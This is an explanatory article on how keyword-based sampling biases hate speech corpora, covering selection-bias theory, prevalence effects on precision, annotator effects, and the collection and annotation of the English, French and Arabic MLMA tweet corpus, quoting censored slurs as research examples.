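# Keyword-based sampling of hate speech corpora and its effects on code-switched and Arabic text

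## Why hate speech corpora are built by keyword search

A hate speech corpus is a collection of posts, usually from social media, in which people have marked each post as hateful or not. Researchers use them to train and test classifiers, which are programs that sort new posts automatically. Platforms receive far more posts than human moderators can read, so they rely on classifiers, and a classifier learns from its corpus what counts as hate.

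Hateful posts are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. Most teams therefore search for posts that contain certain words, phrases or hashtags and label the results, a method usually called keyword-based sampling. This saves a lot of money, but it also determines in advance which kinds of hate a corpus can contain. Choosing search words is harder when posts mix languages or when people write one language in several forms, as Arabic speakers do.

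### From search to classifier

Building and using a corpus takes five steps. A team first retrieves posts, typically through a platform's programming interface (API), which returns either posts that match a query or a small share of everything published. It then removes spam, duplicates and posts in the wrong language. Annotators, who may be specialists or crowdworkers, label each post, and when several people label the same post, the team usually keeps the majority label. The team trains a classifier on most of the labelled posts and tests it on the rest.

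Researchers mainly report a classifier's precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags. For classifiers that rank posts from most to least likely to be hateful, they often report average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A random ranking scores about the share of hateful posts in the collection. When hate is the smallest class, overall scores can hide poor performance on it. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) reported an overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90 for a simple statistical model, but 0.44 and 0.61 for hate speech alone.

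Selection bias is a systematic difference between the posts in a corpus and the posts the corpus is meant to represent. The test posts normally come from the same corpus as the training posts, so they share its bias. A classifier can therefore score well on the test posts and still fail on posts that the keyword search never retrieved.

### Hate speech and offensive language

Definitions of hate speech differ, but most center on attacks on people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnicity, a religion or a gender. Offensive language is a wider category that includes all profanity and rudeness. In a review of 63 datasets, *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) separate group-directed abuse from incivility, which depends more on tone than on substance. Swearing at a referee is uncivil, for example, while calmly writing that immigrants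 are parasites is hateful.

Hate speech shares much of its vocabulary with speech that isn't hateful. Davidson and colleagues point to people who quote rap lyrics containing b\*tch, teenagers who use homophobic slurs while playing video games, and African Americans who use n\*gga in everyday talk. Ousidhoum and colleagues presented the MLMA corpus of English, French and Arabic tweets in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019). The paper makes a similar point with three tweets. The first accuses immigrants of harming society but contains no insult. The second insults a Hispanic person with a slur. The third also contains slurs, but its writer is giving a personal account. A search for slurs would return the last two and miss the first. Researchers call abuse explicit when it uses an abusive word and implicit when it works through stereotype, sarcasm or insinuation.

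Corpora define hate speech differently. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, list eleven criteria for labelling tweets, and a tweet meets the first if it uses a sexist or racial slur. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, told their annotators that no word, however offensive, makes a tweet hateful by itself. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) observe in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that the slur criterion blurs the boundary between offensive and hateful. A quoted lyric containing a slur could be labelled hate speech in one corpus and merely offensive in the other, so figures for "hate" from different corpora are only loosely comparable.

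### The price of a random sample

A random sample consists of posts drawn by chance from everything published on a platform in a given period, language or country. Prevalence is the share of posts in a collection that are hateful. Suppose that prevalence on a platform is 0.3%, which lies within the range of 0.1% to 3% that Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, give for abusive tweets, depending on the label. The expected yield of 10,000 labelled posts is then

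10,000 × 0.003 = 30 hateful posts.

Thirty is an average, and the actual number will often be 25 or 35 by chance. If the team holds back a fifth of the corpus for testing, it has about six hateful posts to test on, and missing one of them lowers recall by 17 percentage points. The 24 left for training cannot cover many targets, let alone many ways of insulting each.

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, spent about $5,000 to have three crowdworkers label each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 52 cents a tweet. At a prevalence of 0.3%, labelling a random sample at that rate would cost about $170 per hateful tweet, and a corpus with 1,000 hateful tweets would require some 333,000 labelled tweets and over $170,000. Rahman and colleagues used existing classifiers to pick out likely tweets, and 14.1% of their final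 set was hateful, which brings the labelling cost to less than $4 per hateful tweet.

Finished corpora contain far more abuse than a random sample would. Vidgen and Derczynski found that on average 36.7% of the content in their 63 datasets was abusive, ranging from 1% to 100%. The average covers every kind of abuse and includes a few datasets that people wrote from scratch, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keyword search. It is still about twelve times the top of the range that Founta and colleagues give.

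### Ways of finding posts

A slur list is a list of search terms that insult people for belonging to a group. The best-known source is Hatebase, an online repository of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. *Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) used 740 English entries from it, of which 427 concerned ethnicity, 147 nationality, 38 religion and 13 gender. Some entries, such as "pancake", "bird" and "charlie", are also everyday words, so an unfiltered Hatebase search also returns posts that use them in their ordinary sense.

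A topic query is a search for a controversial subject or a recurring hostile phrase, such as "immigrant" or "islam terrorism". Hashtags often work the same way, because a tag such as #nomuslimrefugees expresses a position in a dispute and attracts people who argue for or against it.

Other teams start from accounts, collecting either comments on pages likely to attract abuse, such as a politician's, or posts by known offenders. Researchers can also build a boosted random sample by drawing most posts at random and then adding likely cases of hate speech, chosen by word lists, sentiment scores or an existing classifier.

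Keyword search is the most common of these. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found keyword-based sampling in 73 of them, or 54%. Another 26 used selected pages or recipients, 25 used selected senders, and 7 used scores from a model, with some overlap because 47 datasets combine methods. The count of 73 may be low, because Wang and colleagues put the corpus by Founta and colleagues under "other", although word lists helped to choose part of it. They name only four papers under random sampling. Of the four papers they list for Arabic, three used keywords and the fourth collected comments from selected pages on YouTube.

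Researchers build corpora by keyword search partly because it is convenient. Twitter supplied data for 70 of the 135 datasets, and Vidgen and Derczynski attribute its popularity among researchers mainly to an API that made data easy to collect. A keyword query to the API selects and retrieves posts in one step.

### Three influential English corpora

Waseem and Hovy began with a manual search for common slurs and terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results they picked out terms that often appeared in hateful tweets, along with a few prolific users. Their final list of 17 search terms included a racial slur and "feminazi", but most of the rest were topics, catchphrases and hashtags, such as "immigrant", "arab terror", "gamergate" and "MKR", the tag of the Australian cooking programme *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants drew sexist comments. Over two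 months the search returned 136,052 tweets. The two researchers labelled 16,914 of them, and an outside annotator reviewed the labels. Of these tweets, 3,383 were labelled sexist, 1,972 racist (all sent by nine users) and 11,559 neither.

Davidson and colleagues used Hatebase's terms twice. They first searched Twitter for the terms, which led them to 33,458 users, and downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. They then drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets from the timelines that contained a Hatebase term, and had at least three crowdworkers label each one. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, 76% were offensive and only 5% were hateful. The annotators unanimously labeled only 1.3% as hateful. Davidson and colleagues concluded that anyone who must use a word list should choose a short, precise one over a long one with wide coverage, and that the field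 needed hateful training posts found without keywords.

Founta and colleagues tried to keep their sampling partly random. They collected Twitter's 1% public stream from 30 March to 9 April 2017, about 32 million tweets, and removed spam, retweets without new content and non-English tweets. They drew about 70,000 of the 80,000 tweets they labelled at random from this pool. The other 10,000, the boosted sample, had to have a strongly negative sentiment score and contain at least one word from Hatebase or a dictionary of swearwords. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. When the researchers compared 10,000 random tweets with the 10,000 boosted ones, abusive and hateful labels made up almost half of all annotations, and nearly all of these were on boosted tweets. Much of the abuse in this mostly random corpus was therefore selected partly by keyword.

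### Mixed languages and the forms of Arabic

Those three corpora were all built to study English, and their keyword lists are all in English. In other languages, a keyword may match only some of the ways people write.

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one post or conversation, as in "On se voit demain inshallah, don't be late", which switches from French to Arabic to English. A multilingual corpus may contain no code-switching. Wang and colleagues distinguish datasets that hold posts in several languages from those whose individual posts mix languages, and they count nine datasets with mixed posts. Six pair Hindi with English, the others involve Malayalam, Bengali, or Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and none involves French or Arabic. They list the MLMA corpus separately under each of its three languages.

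Arabic speakers also use a formal variety and everyday varieties of the language for different purposes, which is called diglossia. Arab countries share the formal variety, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), in which "I want" is *urīdu*. The everyday varieties, known as dialectal Arabic, differ by region. "I want" is *ʿāyiz* for a man in Cairo, *biddī* in Beirut and *bghīt* in Casablanca. Many people also write Arabic, usually dialectal, in Latin letters and digits. In this system, called Arabizi, the Cairo word becomes "3ayez", with the 3 standing for a consonant that the Latin alphabet lacks.

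Insults also vary by dialect. Wich, Eder and colleagues compared six Arabic corpora in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* (2021) and found that the words most typical of the abusive class in one corpus were specific to the Levantine dialect. A keyword list made from those words would be of limited use in Morocco.

### Slur lists and topic queries distort differently

Slur lists and topic queries bias a corpus differently, although surveys group both under "keywords". Sampling with a slur list over-represents explicit abuse, along with lyrics, banter and quotations that contain the same words, and misses hate expressed without slurs. A topic query can catch implicit abuse, but one subject, or one television programme, may end up representing hate in general. The vocabulary of the English corpora fits this account. Wich et al. found that swearwords and slurs dominate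 the abusive classes of the Davidson et al. and Founta et al. corpora, whereas the words most typical of racism in the Waseem and Hovy corpus are "islam", "muslims" and other religious terms.

The two corpora also differ in the targets of their hate speech. ElSherief and colleagues kept only the tweets from the Waseem and Hovy corpus and the Davidson and colleagues corpus that met their own definition of hate speech, then sorted them by target. All 1,651 tweets kept from Waseem and Hovy concerned religion. Of the 1,327 kept from Davidson and colleagues, 617 concerned ethnicity, 394 sexual orientation and only 46 religion. The search terms cannot fully explain this difference, because nine accounts wrote every racist tweet in the Waseem and Hovy corpus.

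ElSherief and colleagues also searched the same 1% Twitter stream by Hatebase phrase and by hashtag. The phrases yielded 28,318 hateful tweets, nearly half of them about gender and 48 about religion. Three hashtags yielded 290, of which 220 were about ethnicity, 70 about religion and none about gender. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers kept tweets containing slurs only if they addressed another user, and all 70 tweets about religion came from a hashtag that names Muslims. But in any hashtag search, the choice of tags largely determines which groups the collected tweets target.

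The remedies differ too. A corpus built from a slur list needs hateful posts that contain no slur, while one built from topic queries needs plenty of harmless posts about the same topics and hateful posts about other topics.

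## What selecting posts by keyword does to the data in theory

A keyword search determines which posts annotators see, but it doesn't change what those posts mean. Every post in a corpus can therefore be labeled correctly even though the corpus as a whole doesn't represent the platform well. Let x be the text of a post, y its label (1 for hateful, 0 for anything else) and s whether the search retrieves it (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the text. It often lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the same words can be hateful from one writer and a joke or a quotation from another.

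### When selection depends only on the text

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, worked out what happens when s depends on x alone. A plain keyword search fits that description, since the computer checks the text for listed words and knows nothing about the label. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label among retrieved posts is

P(y|x, s=1) = P(s=1|x, y) × P(y|x) / P(s=1|x).

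A keyword search selects posts by their text x, so once the text is fixed, the label y doesn't affect whether a post is selected (s=1), and P(s=1|x, y) equals P(s=1|x). These two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, P(y|x, s=1) = P(s=1|x, y)P(y|x) / P(s=1|x), which leaves P(y|x). A given text is therefore as likely to be hateful inside the corpus as outside it. The search does change P(x), the mix of texts, and P(y), the prevalence of hate speech.

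The proof requires x to include everything that drives the selection, and real corpora often don't meet this condition. Waseem and Hovy, for example, selected partly by user. "Send them home" is more likely to be hateful from one of their prolific users than from a football fan discussing the away supporters, but a classifier given only the text can't distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises when a team searches for a hashtag and deletes it from the posts before training. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes a medical parallel, in which a program estimates tumour size from a scan. The paper shows that discarding noisy scans doesn't change the relation between image and tumour, but selecting patients by their dose of contrast agent does, because the dose affects the image.

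### An invented platform

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 are hateful, and a list of search words matches 10% of the hateful posts and 0.2% of the rest. These numbers are invented.

| | Contains a listed word | Contains none | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Not hateful | 1,994 | 995,006 | 997,000 |
| Total | 2,294 | 997,706 | 1,000,000 |
| Share hateful | 13.1% | 0.27% | 0.3% |

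The search returns 2,294 posts, 300 of them hateful. A random sample of the same size would contain about seven hateful posts, so the search finds 44 times as many for the same amount of labelling. But it misses 90% of the hateful posts on the platform.

The 13.1% figure is correct for posts that contain a listed word, both on the platform and in the corpus. Treating these 300 posts as typical of all 3,000 would be a mistake.

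### Text that the search never retrieves

Zadrozny's theory is fairly reassuring about biased samples, as long as every kind of text has some chance of selection. In one experiment, she used a standard dataset about adults and made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. She then tested several types of classifier on people of all ages. The bias harmed logistic regression, which models P(y|x) directly, less and less as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another given the label, got worse as the biased sample grew.

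That sample included a few older people, but a keyword search never selects posts without a listed word, so collecting more data with the same search can't fill the gap. On the invented platform, a classifier that gives every post a 13.1% chance of being hateful fits the search results perfectly. So does one that gives 13.1% to posts with a listed word and 0.27% to the others. The corpus provides no evidence for choosing the second, even though the first overestimates hate in posts without a listed word 48-fold. A real classifier also uses the other words in a post, and a pretrained language model uses what it learned from other data. Either may help, but the classifier is still extrapolating from posts with a listed word to posts without one.

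The standard correction is to weight each post by P(s=1)/P(s=1|x), so that rarely selected kinds of text count for more. This has no effect in a corpus made only of search results, because every retrieved post had a selection probability of 1 and so gets the same weight. Weighting the missing posts would require dividing by zero. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) makes the same objection to social scientists who label only keyword matches and then run a model on all texts. The model's errors plausibly depend on the words in a text, so its error rate on matching texts may be a poor guide to its error rate on the rest.

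Adding random posts makes the correction possible, but the result depends heavily on a few posts. If the team adds 2,294 random posts, about six will be hateful posts without a listed word, and those six must represent 2,700 such posts.

It is also hard to predict what a search will leave out. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for, and coverage that uses the seemingly precise term "birth control" leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

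They also measured how such a gap affects the detection of hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of their training comments. They started with 100 labelled comments, half of them hateful, and added 1,000 more at random. In one version the initial hateful comments targeted all the religious groups in the data, and in the other they targeted only Muslims. In the Muslim-only version, the final classifier found 49% of the hate against Muslims and 17% of the hate against other groups. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.13 in both versions, so it did not reveal this difference. These are averages over 25 runs, but the test set held only 63 hateful comments about the omitted groups, and a real keyword search would rarely be this one-sided.

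### When a slur becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label well in the corpus but poorly elsewhere. Whether a slur becomes a shortcut depends on what other posts the team adds to the ones it found by keyword.

If the corpus consists only of search results, every post contains a listed word, so merely containing one doesn't distinguish hate speech from other posts. The classifier can still learn that some listed words are stronger signs of hate speech than others, but to do better than that it has to use the surrounding text.

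After the team adds the 2,294 random posts, about 98% of the hateful posts in the mixed corpus contain a listed word, compared with 10% on the platform. These percentages are also the recall of a rule that flags every post with a listed word. A post in the corpus without a listed word is almost certainly harmless, but a listed word doesn't reliably indicate hate, because 87% of the search results are harmless.

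If the team takes its hateful posts from the keyword search and its harmless ones from the random sample, the presence or absence of a listed word almost always reveals the label. With 300 posts of each kind, fewer than one of the harmless posts would be expected to contain a listed word, and a rule that labels a post hateful whenever it contains one would be right more than 99% of the time. On the platform, the same rule would still miss 90% of the hate, and 87% of the posts it flagged would be harmless. The corpus by Founta and colleagues tends toward this problem because of its boosted sample.

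Collecting more data can correct only one of these two mixtures. If the team keeps all its search results, selection depends only on the text, so P(y|x) does not change. With enough random posts, the classifier would eventually learn about hate without slurs. If the team throws out the harmless search results, selection also depends on the label. The chance that a post with a listed word is hateful then rises from 13.1% to nearly 100%, and a larger corpus built the same way would have the same distortion.

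Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, derived a general version of this result. They imagine a population in which a word appears equally often with both labels, and a collector who rejects examples that pair the word with the "wrong" label with probability r. Among the remaining posts that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is

1 / (2 − r).

That is 50% with no rejection, 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so extra data only makes the false pattern look more certain.

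Their starting assumption is that no single word should reveal the label. This suits their example, "amazing" in film reviews, better than it suits a slur. On the invented platform, a listed word makes a post 48 times as likely to be hateful, so a classifier that ignored it would discard good evidence. But the classifier errs if it treats the word as necessary, or nearly sufficient, for a post to be hateful.

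### Scores measured at the wrong prevalence

Precision depends on the collection of posts as well as on the classifier. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the formula. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F (the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags),

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In a test set of 10,000 posts where 30% are hateful, a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate correctly flags 2,400 hateful posts and wrongly flags 350 others, for a precision of 87%. On the invented platform, where prevalence is 0.3%, the same classifier also finds 2,400 hateful posts but wrongly flags 49,850 others, so its precision falls to 4.6%.

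Brabec and colleagues point out that a change in prevalence can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier flags fewer posts, with 50% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. At 30% prevalence its F1 is 0.66, compared with 0.83 for the first classifier. At 0.3% its F1 is 0.32, compared with 0.09 for the first. A team that chose between them by F1 on its keyword corpus would deploy the classifier that performs worse at the lower prevalence.

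The prevalence of abusive language also varies by platform. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) cites estimates from 0.001% to 8%. At 8%, the first classifier would have a precision of 58%.

Researchers can rarely observe this directly, because they need an independent record of which detections are real. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used official calendars of economic announcements to check a detector that identified the times of those announcements from share-index futures prices. Precision was 100% and 91% on two sets of dates where announcements were common. On a third set, where only about a tenth of the dates had an announcement, precision was 18.3%, far below the 95.5% average of the first two sets but close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula.

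That prediction used the detector's recall on the third set, which someone with only the first two sets wouldn't have known. It was about 66%, compared with 90% on the first set. The formula reliably predicts precision on new data only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. This requires both the hateful and the harmless posts in the test set to resemble those on the platform, but keyword-based sampling changes both groups.

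The 4.6% is only as reliable as that assumption. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of hateful posts with a listed word but 20% of those without, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts with a listed word but 0.1% of those without. A corpus of search results would still show a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. On the platform, recall would fall to 26%, and precision would be 42% because harmless posts with listed words, which are harder to classify, are rare there. Correcting for prevalence alone would greatly underestimate precision in this case and miss the fall in recall.

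### Annotators who react to the slur

So far y has been the correct label, but a corpus contains annotators' judgements. If a slur makes annotators more likely to label a post hateful, their labels add a second distortion to the one from keyword selection. Suppose annotators correctly mark all 300 hateful search results but also mark a fifth of the 1,994 harmless ones. The corpus then has 699 posts labelled hateful, a prevalence of 30%, and 57% of those posts are harmless. More labelling under the same conditions won't help. Test scores won't reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistake and a classifier scores higher by repeating it.

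This is one reason the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) attributes misleading links between words and labels to sampling and annotation together. Sometimes the link is written into the annotation rules, as in Waseem and Hovy's slur criterion.

Annotators often disagree about how to read slurs, even when they belong to the groups the slurs target. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge texts containing n\*gger, f\*ggot, b\*tch or their variants, with 100 texts for each slur. Agreement across the questions was 0.06 for the first word, 0.15 for the second and 0.21 for the third, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Annotators' decisions to report a text depended on whether the use was derogatory and whom it targeted,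 and some answers changed with the assumed identity of the author. Only 21 people took part. The result shows that labels on such posts are unstable, but not that annotators mark too many of them as hateful.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black content as toxic, so annotators' beliefs can also lead them to miss toxic content.

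The search may even affect labels by changing the proportion of hateful posts that annotators see. In visual tasks, people are usually less willing to report a target when targets are rare, although some experiments have found the opposite. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* examines both effects in people looking for cancerous blood cells. If hate speech annotators behave similarly, the same post could receive one label in a batch where 13% of posts are hateful and another in a batch where 0.3% are.

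### Predictions that data can test

Neither coverage nor platform precision can be measured from a keyword corpus alone, because it lacks the necessary posts. Measuring coverage requires labels on posts that contain none of the search words. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a suitable design in *GENDIS*. For each of India, Kenya and Nigeria, they labelled 1,500 YouTube comments found by keyword, 1,500 drawn at random and 200 that contained none of their search terms. They looked for any mention of gender, hostile or not, and found one in 66% of the keyword comments and between 24% and 35% of the random ones.

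Hate is much harder to study this way because it is much rarer. On the invented platform, 200 posts without a listed word would contain about 0.5 hateful posts on average. Checking whether P(y|x) stays the same also takes a large random sample, because it requires comparing posts with the same words from a search and from a random sample. Only about 23 of 10,000 random posts would include any listed word, and three of those would be hateful.

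Shortcuts are easier to test for than precision at real prevalence is to measure. Researchers can keep the corpus size and labelling rules fixed, change only the sampling, and test the resulting classifiers on posts from outside the keyword search. Measuring precision at real prevalence requires a large labelled random sample, such as the tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), each labelled by three native speakers.

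To test the labels, researchers have to keep the posts the same and change the annotation conditions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) did this with tweets from the corpus by Davidson and colleagues. Some annotators chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on one screen, while others judged all their tweets for hate speech and then judged them again for offensive language. The same approach would work for testing the effect of the share of hateful posts in a batch, or the effect of a slur, using pairs of posts that differ only in whether they contain one.

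## How an English, French and Arabic tweet corpus was collected in 2019

The MLMA corpus holds 13,014 labelled tweets, of which 5,647 are in English, 4,014 in French and 3,353 in Arabic. Nedjma Ousidhoum and four colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built it because most research on hate speech dealt with English, and studies of other languages usually covered one language at a time. To make the corpora comparable, they started with roughly the same search phrases in each language, but the results differed so much that they rewrote the list for each one.

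### Three revisions of the search list

The first list had 15 "more or less equivalent" phrases per language. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* reports that the team used it to look for 1,000 tweets, which could mean 1,000 for each phrase or 1,000 for the whole list. The second reading is more likely, because Ousidhoum's doctoral thesis, *On the Importance and Challenges of the Experimental Design* (2021), describes selecting 1,000 tweets that contained the 15 phrases.

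These first phrases were common slurs and demeaning expressions, such as "go back to where you come from". Searching for that phrase found many English tweets, but its Arabic equivalent found far fewer. The team revised the lists three times, each time checking the results, dropping phrases that people were unlikely to use and adding others. They noticed that arguments about controversial subjects attracted a lot of abuse, so they searched for feminism in general, for illegal immigrants in English, for Iran in Arabic and for "Islamo-gauchisme" in French, a term that accuses the left of siding with Islamism. They then searched for the insults that kept appearing in those arguments.

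The topic queries were partly a way to find more insults to search for. This makes sense for a team that doesn't know in advance how people insult each other in a given language, but it also made the three lists less alike. A phrase stayed on a list if it turned up abuse, so after three rounds each list reflected both the habits of that language's Twitter users and the controversies the researchers had thought to look up.

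The paper gives no collection dates and no count of tweets per search term. At least one English tweet calls for Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, which the Senate approved in October 2018, so part of the corpus predates the paper by about a year.

### What remains of the search terms

In her thesis, Ousidhoum refers to keywords released with the corpus. However, her Hugging Face upload, *nedjmaou/MLMA_hate_speech*, has four data files (two for English and one each for French and Arabic) but no keyword file. The introduction on the project's GitHub page describes the columns and the code but doesn't mention a keyword list.

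*Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets* (Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung, 2020) uses keyword lists to score eleven corpora for selection bias. Its example keywords for MLMA are n\*\*\*\*r, "invasion" and "attack" in English, "migrant", *sale* ("filthy") and m\*ngol in French, and the words for "woman", "camels" and "pig" in Arabic. These are not a reliable record of the 2019 queries, because the researchers adapted the lists to make the corpora comparable. The paper gives the same English examples for the corpora by Waseem and Hovy and by Founta and colleagues, and the same Arabic examples for two other Arabic corpora. For French, the researchers used only a subset of the keywords.

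The words that recur in the tweets also hint at how they were collected. In English, they include ret\*rd, m\*ngoloid, c\*nt, tw\*t, f\*ggot, sp\*c and "feminazi". In French, they include m\*ngol, att\*rdé ("ret\*rded"), *gauchiste* ("leftist") and the slang terms *renois* (Black people) and *rebeus* (Arabs). The Arabic tweets repeat *khanāzīr* ("pigs") and an expression about drinking camel urine that people use to humiliate Arabs from the Arabian Peninsula.

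Some tweets look like accidental matches. One French tweet describes a view where the gaze lingers, and its verb, *s'attarde*, is spelled almost like the insult att\*rdé. Another is a news item about a cyclist who invented an attack by migrants. An Arabic tweet is a football fan's prayer for the Cairo club Al Ahly and for Africa. The annotators labelled all three "normal", so they can serve as harmless examples for a classifier, but they represent only harmless tweets that resemble something the team searched for.

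### Cleaning, and the removal of mixed-language tweets

The team kept only original tweets and deleted obvious spam. They removed emojis and unreadable characters, though some English tweets still contain codes for laughing faces. They also replaced usernames with "@user" and links with "@url". They acknowledge that this left annotators without enough context. Many of the released tweets also break off mid-sentence, and one of the two English files lacks common function words, which leaves lines such as "yeah nowadays much make eye contact".

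The paper reports code-switching in English tweets, some of which contained Hindi, Spanish or French words. The thesis says there were "a few tweets" of this kind. Some French tweets contained Arabizi and were most likely written by bilingual North Africans. The team removed "most of these tweets" to avoid misleading the annotators and described the remaining ones as noise. It isn't clear whether "these tweets" includes the English ones or only the French ones. The paper gives no figures for how many mixed tweets the team found, removed or missed, and doesn't explain how the team recognised them. At least one English tweet left in the corpus contains Swahili, which the paper doesn't mention.

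The researchers deliberately removed tweets that mixed languages, so the corpus is nearly useless for studying code-switching. A classifier trained on the French part has almost no examples of Arabizi to learn from. If the researchers guessed correctly about who writes such tweets, removing them also reduced the share of North Africans among the people who wrote the French tweets, both hostile and harmless.

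Arabic needed different treatment because writers commonly mix MSA with a dialect, so the team kept the mixture. They searched for "derogatory terms adapted to different circumstances" and obtained a corpus that combines MSA with several dialects. Their example is *bāyra*, a dialectal insult for an unmarried woman, translated in the paper as "maiden" and, more accurately, in the thesis as "spinster". The paper does not name the dialects, and the tweets are not labelled by variety, so readers cannot tell from the labels whether the corpus covers Moroccan insults as well as Egyptian ones.

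In her thesis, Ousidhoum compared the MLMA tweets that target people for their religion with an earlier corpus of sectarian Arabic tweets, collected by searching for the names of sects. The earlier corpus was mostly in MSA, while hers had more colloquial words. She attributes the difference in topics to region and period. The search words may also have contributed, because the name of a sect is more likely to appear in formal writing than an insult like *bāyra*.

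### Five questions for five annotators

Before labelling the corpus, the team ran a pilot with 100 tweets per language on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Three workers labelled each tweet and could suggest labels of their own. The workers kept confusing race, ethnicity and nationality, so the team merged these into "origin". It also added disgust and shock to the emotion labels, and socialists to the target groups, because many workers had suggested them.

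For the main corpus, five workers answered five questions about each tweet:

- Directness: does the tweet name its target explicitly, or does the reader have to work it out?
- Hostility type: is it abusive (meaning that it sounds dangerous), hateful, offensive, disrespectful, fearful out of ignorance, or normal?
- Target attribute: does it concern origin, gender, sexual orientation, religion, disability or something else?
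- Target group: which of 16 categories does it target, such as women, immigrants or a single individual?
- Annotator's sentiment: does the worker feel shock, sadness, disgust, anger, fear, confusion or indifference?

The team asked for native speakers with a reputation score above 0.90 and wrote the instructions in English, French and Modern Standard Arabic. They rejected work that looked random or seemed to rely on machine translation, and they gave workers Urban Dictionary definitions for some English slang. The paper mentions no such help for Arabic dialects, although a native speaker of one dialect may not know the insults of another.

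Agreement between annotators was low. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.153 for English, 0.244 for French and 0.202 for Arabic. The team considers this comparable to other complex annotation projects. Annotators for *Explain the Flag* (2026) reached 0.54 in English and 0.74 in French, but they answered only one question, with the options yes, unsure and no. The MLMA figures are also hard to interpret because they are averages over five questions. Differences in how annotators feel about a tweet aren't mistakes, but they presumably lower the average as much as disagreements over whether the tweet is hostile.

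Each tweet has a single label for target attribute and another for target group, but it can have several for hostility type and sentiment. For these last two categories, Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019) explain on the GitHub page that they kept labels on which at least two annotators agreed. If each of five workers gave one answer per category, at most two labels could pass. But English tweets have an average of 3.1 sentiment labels, against 1.7 in French and 1.3 in Arabic, and one English tweet about people dressing up for Halloween is labelled fearful, abusive, hateful, disrespectful and normal. Either workers could tick several answers or the team didn't always apply the rule.

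Annotators marked indifference on a similar share of tweets in each language (51% in English, 51% in French and 54% in Arabic), although the team observes that they were more often indifferent to French and Arabic tweets. The languages differ much more in the other emotions. Annotators marked disgust on 61% of the English tweets, 15% of the French and 23% of the Arabic. The English tweets may have been more disgusting, or the English-speaking workers may have ticked more boxes.

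### How much of the corpus is hateful

The prevalence of hate speech in the MLMA corpus depends on how one groups the hostility labels. In later experiments that needed a yes-or-no label, Ousidhoum and colleagues counted a tweet as toxic unless its only hostility label was "normal". The published counts imply that this rule makes 88% of the English tweets, 80% of the French and 73% of the Arabic toxic. Counting only tweets labeled "hateful" lowers the figures to 23%, 10% and 23%.

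The gap is partly due to the category "offensive", which covers 71% of the English tweets, and partly to contradictory labels. In English, 698 tweets are labelled both "normal" and something else, and the broad rule counts all of them as toxic. People who reuse the corpus face the same choice. The *arabic hate speech superset*, a later collection that merges the Arabic tweets with other Arabic datasets, labels each post as hateful or not. MLMA could contribute 755 or 2,438 hateful Arabic tweets to it, depending on how "hateful" is defined.

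Workers labelled each tweet as direct or indirect according to whether the tweet names its target. Among tweets that aren't purely normal, 89% of the English ones are "indirect", compared with 31% in both French and Arabic. Many one-line insults name nobody, so the label covers explicit abuse such as "ok ret\*rd". It also covers implicit abuse, such as a French tweet that proposes birth control in Africa as "prevention". The label therefore can't show how much slur-free hate the searches found.

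### Why the targets differ between languages

The biggest differences between the three parts of the corpus are in the target attributes.

| Target attribute | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2,448 (43%) | 2,266 (56%) | 877 (26%) |
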